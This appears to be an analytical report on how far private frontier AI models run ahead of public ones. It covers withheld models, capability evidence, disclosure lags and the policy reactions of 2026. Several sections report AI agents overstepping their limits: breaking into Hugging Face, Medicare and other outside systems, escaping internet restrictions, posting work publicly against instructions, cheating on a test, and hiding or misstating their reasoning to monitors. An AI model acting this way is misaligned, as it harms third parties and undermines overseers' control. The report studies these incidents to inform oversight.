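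Some of the proofs were wrong or incomplete. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. About 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, but as of that date nobody had confirmed that the Lean versions state the same problems as the originals.

The model was also cheap to run. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated at $100 to $1,000. Many university departments could afford that, so running costs do not explain why OpenAI kept the model private.

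On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with an unreleased Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. According to Understanding AI, the proof can now be wrong only if all of those programs have unnoticed bugs. The Lean code must also state the hypothesis correctly, but the statement is short enough for experts to check by reading. Mathematicians do not yet know what ideas the proof contains and expect to spend months working them out.

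Checking a proof can't show how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge is an expert, and the problem may have been closer to a solution than people thought. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared work on a rival proof written without AI, and mathematicians are still reviewing his 900-page draft.

Still, the result surprised people who had only public evidence. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous list that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. This suggests a large visibility gap in mathematics, though events with a 10% chance do happen. Understanding AI also says this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics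 and coding, in which case the gap in most other skills could be much smaller.

### What the public versions refuse

Release lag ends when a model goes on sale, but dilution lasts as long as the company keeps its filters on. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests. As with the first Astra, customers can therefore read about the models' most dangerous skills but can't use them.

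GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Stix and colleagues predicted that companies would increasingly keep such models for themselves. OpenAI sold this one, although it may have a better model that it hasn't released.

Filters can also affect ordinary work. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks. IBTimes UK noted that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine where a fallback model had taken over. Anthropic's filters for the earlier Fable 5 send suspicious requests to an older model, and something similar probably happened here. If so, about 7% of these office-style tasks triggered the safeguards.

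Tests without safeguards give some idea of what the filters block. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on 28 September that it had tested a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's filters against hacking. In 29% of simulated runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation harmed no real systems, but it showed a growing ability to attack and a tendency to do so without instructions, neither of which an ordinary subscriber would see.

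OpenAI's own test of similar behaviour had a very different result. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reported that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time and Astra never did. The two tests used different tasks, so both results may be accurate. But someone who read only the launch post would have concluded that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor, the opposite of what the Institute's report suggested.

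Dilution through smaller models has shrunk, at least for paying customers. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol scores within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, at about a fifth of the cost per task. It also says Sol beats the original Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. If those figures are right, people who choose the cheaper model lose little in ordinary use. Nearly all the remaining dilution comes from blocked skills, especially hacking.

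Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in August that he opposed reserving powerful models for "a chosen few", according to Khaleej Times. Astra does not fully meet that standard, since only selected testers get its strongest hacking abilities.

### What employees told Axios

The most direct claim of a large gap comes from the insiders who told Mills about "far more powerful" unreleased models. She published her Axios article on 24 November, a week after GPT-6.2 went on sale, so her sources were presumably comparing the private models with recent public ones.

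The sources said that recent advances had shocked researchers at both companies and that the newest models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of these models hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them, or give a false account of it. But Mills also wrote that the internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, so "far more powerful" could mean anything from one generation ahead to close to that level.

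Many of these people want their employers to stop releasing or training such models, so they have a reason to stress how powerful the models are. But in the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that stronger models exist. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

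Some insiders would like to keep frontier models inside the companies and sell products built with them, in fields such as science and business. The release lag for the models themselves would then never end. The public would see finished proofs and designs but would have to guess how capable the models behind them were.

### OpenAI's figures on its own progress

Two days before the Axios article, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal measurements of pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text and code. These measurements are more useful than an anonymous account. Pachocki wrote that publishing them would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent.

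If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its error on that token is −ln p. Log-perplexity is the average error over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln p.

Lower scores are better. A score of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37%. OpenAI computes the score on company code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki connected each score with the abilities listed in this table, and the probabilities follow from the formula.

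| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | New abilities that OpenAI cannot yet name |

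According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. After it switched to a model at about 0.76, answers began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects more surprises at 0.68 to 0.70 and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. So even if a company published every score, people would still not know what its next model could do.

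The essay's graph includes both public and private models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saw little difference on the graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He saw a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. These measurements support the Axios sources' claim about OpenAI, but they come from OpenAI itself.

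The graph is also the best evidence that the gap is growing. A footnote to the essay mentions a steep acceleration in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and spending on computing, and only partly to automation. If release lags have stayed the same, this acceleration has widened the gap. Pachocki thinks that AI-driven research could bring a wave of further advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, also finds "remarkable acceleration" in the graph.

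The curve should be read cautiously because it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that this later stage produced almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. A private model's lead in pretraining could therefore be much larger or smaller than its lead in practice. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models would look worse than they are. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of test data.

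Nobody knows the lowest possible error, though it must be above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. If the floor were 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove about 38% of the avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same step would remove 13%. Without knowing the floor, nobody can convert the distance between GPT-6.2 and its successor into months or points on another scale.

### What limits the size of the gap

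Competitors' public models limit how much capability any one company can hide. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. InfoCity reports ratings of 1,318 for Astra and 1,271 for Fable on a 3D-modelling test. If these work like chess ratings, people would prefer Astra's output about 57% of the time. The two models are close enough that if either company kept its next model private, the public would still have a rival model close in capability to that company's last one.

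The private models may also be close to each other in capability. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, in September 2026. In November, only about two months later, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one, though they had already been working on a rival proof in September. Both companies were keeping their best mathematical models private, so this competition did not narrow the gap for the public.

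Open-weight models limit the gap in a different way. Anyone can download their weights, run them and remove the safeguards, so a company's filters can't hide a skill that an open-weight model also has. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average on its general capability index. Adding the three-and-a-half-month lag for Mythos gives about six and a half months, or eight points at 15 points a year, as a rough upper estimate of the gap between the private frontier and what a determined member of the public could test without filters. This estimate also falls within Kokotajlo's range.

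This estimate could be too low, since Epoch's figure is an average over several years and is more than a year old. The figure also covers general ability, and open-weight models may be further behind in hacking than in writing or coding. Some open-weight developers train on the outputs of leading public models. People would most need the limit if the leading companies stopped releasing their best systems, but open-weight models would probably then fall further behind, which would weaken it.

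### What companies choose to announce

Companies chose to publish nearly all of this evidence, and their choices can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Leech and colleagues report that, for its mathematics release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and claims results on 372, or about 9%. The share is about 6% if only full solutions count. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. The sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, but people who saw only the 45% figure would have had a very different idea of the model. Only ten of the proofs come with the prompts OpenAI used, so outsiders can't easily give the same work to a public model and measure the difference.

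Companies also have reasons to exaggerate. Proofs of famous problems attract customers and investors, and Anthropic is now publicly traded. Failures, and strengths that would worry regulators, are easier to leave out. Even the date of first internal use is imprecise, because a company might count from the first test of an unfinished version or from the day all its engineers got access, which could be weeks later.

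OpenAI has published figures that compare its public and private models on the same scale. Hindustan Times found no comparable figures from other companies, and Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. Until Anthropic does, the evidence that its private models are far ahead of Fable 5.2 consists mainly of one very long proof and claims from unnamed sources in Axios.

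## How long incidents inside AI companies took to become public

Companies chose when to publish the proofs and test scores that show how good their private models are. They have less control over when incidents become public, because someone outside the company may notice first. Between April and September 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' systems or got past limits set by their developers. In four of the six cases with the best records, the public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it began.

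### Six incidents and their dates

The break-in at Hugging Face was the most serious incident. OpenAI's technical report dates it to 11–13 July, when the company's models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose AI agent was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert notified OpenAI of strange activity in its own network, and by the next day it had connected this to Hugging Face and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted.

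On 20 July OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about an unreleased model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model had got around its restrictions and posted its work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, although it had been told to post only to the company's internal chat. OpenAI withdrew the model, added safeguards and restored limited access several weeks before telling the public. OpenAI did not date the GitHub episode, but Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* puts it at least ten weeks before the announcement, so no later than about 11 May. Other people had seen the posted work and reused its method in their own entries to a public coding contest, without knowing how the work had got there.

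Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August and emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). The portal held national statistics, and neither the government nor OpenAI found evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

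Anthropic's cases came from hacking tests that it wrongly believed had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic began reviewing old tests on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

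Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, a security firm that had also worked on Anthropic's tests. *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026) reports that Irregular alerted Google at the end of July, and that Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Google was by then one of the few AI laboratories that had not disclosed a security lapse.

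On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had published an account of the incident by 25 September, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

| Incident | Event (2026) | Developer found out | Developer told victim or government | Public found out | Who revealed it | Days from event to public |
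|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5; 10 for OpenAI's role |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | By about 11 May | Soon afterwards | No known victim | 20 July | OpenAI | At least 70 |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister | 97 |
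| Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 for the earliest |
| Gemini tests | May | End of July | Date unknown | 18 September | Google, after a newspaper asked | 110–140 |
| OpenAI's network escape | 20 September | By 25 September | No known victim | By 25 September | OpenAI | 5 or fewer |

The shortest incident disclosure lag was five days or less, and the longest was between 110 and 140 days. The median is about 84 days if we take 70 days for the long-horizon model and the middle of the range for Anthropic and Google. Some dates are missing, but any dates consistent with the table give a median between about 80 and 110 days.

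The 84-day delay is a little shorter than the release lag of at least 105 days for Claude Mythos. At 15 points of progress a year, the private frontier would advance by about three and a half points in 84 days. Someone alarmed in September by news of an incident may be reacting to what a model could do in June.

In the spring, OpenAI's agents wrote messages on a dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode a day later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). If "spring" means March to May, the lag was three to six months, and including this case raises the median slightly, to about 97 days across seven cases.

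### Time unnoticed and time undisclosed

Each lag includes the time before the developer finds out about an incident and the time before anyone then tells the public. Anthropic took at least 85 days to find its earliest incident and published six days later. OpenAI knew what its long-horizon model had done, since it quickly took down the GitHub post, but the public didn't learn of the incident for at least ten weeks. In May, OpenAI had announced that the same model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, and Transformer points out that the announcement didn't mention misbehaviour.

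Both problems affected the Medicare case. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and another 29 before it emailed the government. The government then took 14 days to make the breach public. OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

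It can also be hard to say when a developer "found out" about an incident. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents getting internet access they should not have had. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the test that later produced the Hugging Face break-in, and they decided there was no need to stop it. Another alert, on 5 July, uncovered a serious compromise of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, but testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in began. The company later acknowledged that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. The public heard about them in August, when OpenAI published its technical report.

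Google knew about the Gemini incidents for about seven weeks before it confirmed them. It said they did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm, and compared them to a "bug bounty" programme, in which companies invite outsiders to look for security flaws. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, objected that AI models were going beyond their limits and carrying out real attacks. Google did tell the three companies and the federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, and it said that Gemini stopped after identifying the systems as real. Google's argument is reasonable if disclosure is meant to help victims, but weaker if it is meant to let people judge what the models can do, because even a harmless break-in shows that a model can break into real systems.

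OpenAI reasoned similarly about the wiki. Its officials knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company later said it had not considered the episode a security incident and had already reported similar behaviour. No clear external standard determined whether OpenAI had to disclose it, and Transformer reports that state laws may not have required the company to report even the Hugging Face break-in.

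The criticism over the wiki changed OpenAI's practice. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with accounts of six earlier incidents. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discovery dates of 25 May, 9 July and 9 August for five of them, so OpenAI had known about those five for 38 to 114 days before publishing them. It had previously waited until it had several cases to publish together, but under the new policy it plans to publish sooner, even when it hasn't fully fixed the problem.

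In the oldest of the six incidents, in October 2025, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. This appears to be one of the cases that Financial Express lists as discovered on 25 May. If so, it was discovered after about seven months and made public almost four months later.

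The network escape of 20 September happened four days after OpenAI published the framework and became public within five days. That is encouraging, but it is a single case. OpenAI also paused much of its work on its strongest models at about the same time, which would have been hard to do without giving a reason.

### Whether it helps if a victim notices

Among the six cases, Hugging Face is the only victim known to have noticed a break-in itself, and the public knew within five days. Companies or their testing partners found the Medicare, Anthropic and Gemini incidents by reviewing old records, and those took about three to four and a half months to become public. This fits the expectation that incidents become public sooner when the victim notices them, but there is only one such case. The September escape became public just as quickly, and it had no victim.

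A victim that notices an incident can help make it public, because it detects the incident early and has its own reasons to publish. The case of the long-horizon model shows that early detection isn't enough when only people inside the company know. Most victims, however, noticed nothing. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not detected the intrusions, and Albanese said investigators would look into why government systems had missed the breach. Hugging Face, a technology company, used its own AI tools to detect and analyse the attack, so it was probably better at this than most.

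The discovery of the Hugging Face break-in also brought other incidents to light. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. About a week later, Irregular told Google about the Gemini incident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review it started partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*.

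The lags in these three cases depend heavily on how long before July each incident happened. If Anthropic's tests had gone wrong in January, the same review would have produced a lag of more than six months. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the reviews might have started later or not at all, though OpenAI might still have found the break-in through its own alert on 19 July.

### Which models were involved

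None of the six incidents is known to have involved a model in the form that ordinary customers used. An internal research prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part, but its usual protections against hacking had been reduced for the test. OpenAI first described the prototype as a "pre-release model", then corrected this a week later, saying it had never intended to release the prototype. The Medicare agent was also internal and lacked the normal safeguards of a public model.

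Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, all tested without the filters used in the company's products. Anthropic said those filters would have blocked the behaviour. Google has not disclosed which version of Gemini was involved.

Customers could not have discovered any of this by using the products, but they notice quickly when a product harms them. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted some users' files and databases without permission. By 12 July, during the Hugging Face break-in, the case was in an incident database run by the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, as *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The entry does not date the first deletion, so the lag can't be calculated, but the users knew what they had lost and which product had deleted it.

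An incident can also reveal that a model exists. When OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in, it told the public about a research prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype, so it would have had little reason to mention it without the break-in.

### Incidents that nobody has found

The table includes only incidents that became public, so it leaves out any that nobody has found and is biased towards short lags. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, makes this point about models that escape their restrictions. OpenAI noticed the escapes largely because the models were trying to deliver finished work and made no effort to hide it. A model that escaped for another reason might go unnoticed.

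Recent incidents add to the bias because those that take a long time to become public are not yet known. If the network escape of 20 September had taken as long to become public as the Medicare breach, nobody outside OpenAI would have heard about it until 26 December. If incidents happened at a steady rate, and half became public after 10 days and half after 100, someone looking back over the last 200 days would know about 95% of the quick ones and 50% of the slow ones. About two thirds of the known incidents would be quick, although the true share would be half.

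If two more incidents like these were still hidden and had longer lags than Google's, the median lag would rise from 84 days to about 101. Four such incidents would raise it to about 115.

There are good reasons to think such cases exist. OpenAI said its six reports did not cover all known or ongoing cases, or reflect the full range or severity of incidents. It has admitted some others only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software. Anthropic's review found problems in six of 141,006 test runs, but it covered only cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. The table also omits the control problems that employees described to Axios, because IBTimes UK's account of them gives no dates.

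Public databases can't fill this gap. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that existing reporting processes rely largely on publicly available data, which leaves out an agent's reasoning and browsing history. These records often show whether a model knew it was breaking the rules. Anthropic used its models' written reasoning to conclude that Opus 4.7 had recognised that a system was real and continued anyway, which an outsider could not have known from the damage alone.

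The bias may matter less for the most harmful incidents. Damage attracts attention, and the Hugging Face break-in, the worst of the six, was one of the two fastest to become public. So hidden incidents are probably milder on average than known ones. But an incident that does little damage can still reveal a lot about what a model can do. OpenAI's long-horizon model hurt nobody when it posted its work on GitHub, but it had spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, where earlier models had given up.

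## Political events from 2022 to 2026 and what set them off

The hidden-frontier argument depends on politicians acting on what becomes visible, and four episodes since 2022 offer a rough test of this. They work as natural experiments, because events rather than researchers changed what people could see. In each one, something about AI became visible on a known date, and the test covers how officials, legislators and companies responded over the next three months. If the simplest version of the argument is right, responses should follow public releases, and models that nobody can buy should draw little reaction.

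| Episode | What the public could see | What stayed hidden | What the reaction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | A free chatbot | GPT-4, already trained | Public release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Anthropic's account of its hacking ability | The model itself, except to selected partners | A company's announcement |
| Hugging Face break-in, 16–21 July 2026 | A victim's report and OpenAI's admission | The research prototype that did most of it | An incident |
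| Axios report, 24 November 2026 | Anonymous accounts from insiders | The newest models at OpenAI and Anthropic | Statements by insiders |

Four cases can't prove much. Elections, product launches and scandals fall inside the same three-month windows, and the table includes an episode only if something became public.

### ChatGPT, and GPT-4 behind it

OpenAI had sold developers access to language models since 2020, and Altman said in January 2023 that developers had been able to use the model underlying ChatGPT for about ten months before ChatGPT launched. Few people outside the software industry had noticed. ChatGPT let anyone with an internet connection use the technology through a free chat page, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users within about two months.

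Politicians did little in the three months that followed. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks, and Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a ChatGPT-written resolution urging the House to examine AI. Competitors moved faster. Google, which had kept a comparable chatbot largely to itself, announced a public rival in February.

ChatGPT did much more to show people what AI could do than to improve it. Its release is weak evidence about the effects of secrecy, because anyone willing to write a few lines of code could already have tried a similar model. But it suggests that, for political purposes, the release lag lasts until ordinary people can use a model easily, which may be long after a company starts selling it.

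GPT-4 is a better test. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, so for seven months the public was debating weaker models than OpenAI's best. Some people had used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft had built it into its Bing search engine in February. That version unsettled a *New York Times* columnist by telling him it loved him. Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The White House invited the heads of AI companies to a meeting in early May, and Altman testified to the Senate later that month.

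The timing fits the simple claim well, but AI development did not slow down. No leading laboratory stopped training in response to the letter. President Biden's executive order requiring companies to report safety tests to the government came in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT. Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

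### Mythos Preview, which almost nobody could use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model generally because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. About 40 technology companies would get access, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026). They would use it in Project Glasswing, a programme to fix flaws before attackers found them.

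The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*. They could probably respond so quickly because Anthropic had been talking to officials before the announcement.

Some of those officials were relying on Anthropic's claims. The Federal Reserve had no access to Mythos for at least three months, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's reporting. Other parts of the government could check the claims, since the National Security Agency was already using the model to look for flaws in government software.

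It isn't entirely clear who decided to hold Mythos back. Anthropic presented the decision as its own. But Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that officials' precautions included having Anthropic delay the public release until they had worked everything out (Gökkoyun and Zengin Okay, 2026, *Bessent ve Powell, Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli Mythos'un siber risklerini bankalarla görüştü*).

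Concern soon spread beyond the banks. Gokmen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos throws White House AI strategy into ‘chaos’*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* account of an April call between Vice President JD Vance and the heads of the main AI companies. Vance was alarmed that such models could enable attacks that local governments were unprepared for. Officials also asked Anthropic to pause plans to give Mythos to more operators of critical infrastructure.

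By early May the White House, which had spent a year removing AI rules, was discussing a formal government review of new models before release, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*. A draft executive order would have let companies voluntarily share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony after industry objections, according to *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026).

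Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, reduces the period to 30 days, keeps it voluntary, and specifies that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. The period counts back from the date a company plans to share a model with outside partners, so a model the company intends to keep for itself has no such date, although under the order developers can ask the government to assess models still under development.

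Mythos does not fit the simple claim well. Officials reacted 42 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model, and 63 days before ordinary customers could use anything comparable. The Decoder lists other causes, including public concern in both parties and the departure in March of David Sacks, who had led the administration's deregulation of AI. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reports that advanced models had increased banks' fear of an outage that would stop them sending money. A model that is only good at AI research would not alarm any group as rich and well organised as the banks, whose regulators can call a meeting at short notice.

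### The restrictions on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its foreign staff, from using either model. The company had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched the models off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

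The order was an "is-informed" letter, with which the department tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies the two powers that the letter invoked:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
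- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both powers already existed, but the department used them in new ways. It treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

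The cause of the order is disputed. Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model Anthropic tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the finding that alarmed the government was not evidence of a new frontier capability.

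*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another explanation, which comes from a single source. Officials reportedly feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this with it. The company was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time over being designated a supply-chain risk, and bad relations may have made the government more likely to issue an order than a request.

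The department exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day, after 19 days without it. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests, which left the public version slightly more restricted than before.

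OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before launch, and they asked for a staggered release. On 26 June OpenAI made it available only to customers the government had approved. The request came after the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy raised concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI called its participation voluntary but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

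After more government testing, OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. A source told Axios (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026) that the government had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that companies alone decide when to release models and need no permission. By that account, the restriction had no legal basis beyond OpenAI's consent. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, described the situation since Mythos as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

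Officials restricted Fable after its public release and a reported weakness in its safeguards. They restricted GPT-5.6 after a private preview, before the public had seen it. Both restrictions controlled who could use the model but let the companies continue training. The AI Futures Project notes that the Fable order did not delay development but may have delayed some internal use, because it covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

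The restrictions increased the release lag, L. At 15 points of progress a year, a 19-day delay adds about 0.8 points to the gap and a 13-day delay adds about 0.5. These increases are small, but unwelcome to anyone who wants the public to see the frontier sooner. The restrictions also did not prevent the next accident, the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own testing and began on 11 July, two days after GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

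### The Hugging Face disclosure and the calls for pacing

The Hugging Face break-in was a clear focusing event, even though no customer was using the models in the form involved. After OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, the companies made the first substantial changes. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had found its own break-ins by then, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

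Legislators took longer. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in by 11 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) describes a House hearing on 15 September at which members of both parties questioned Bessent about AI, with protesters present. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, so the campaign may explain some of that attention.

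OpenAI and Anthropic paused before Hawley's investigation, so the investigation could not have caused the pauses. The companies may have hoped to avoid regulation, but a simpler explanation is that their own systems had failed and they needed time to fix them.

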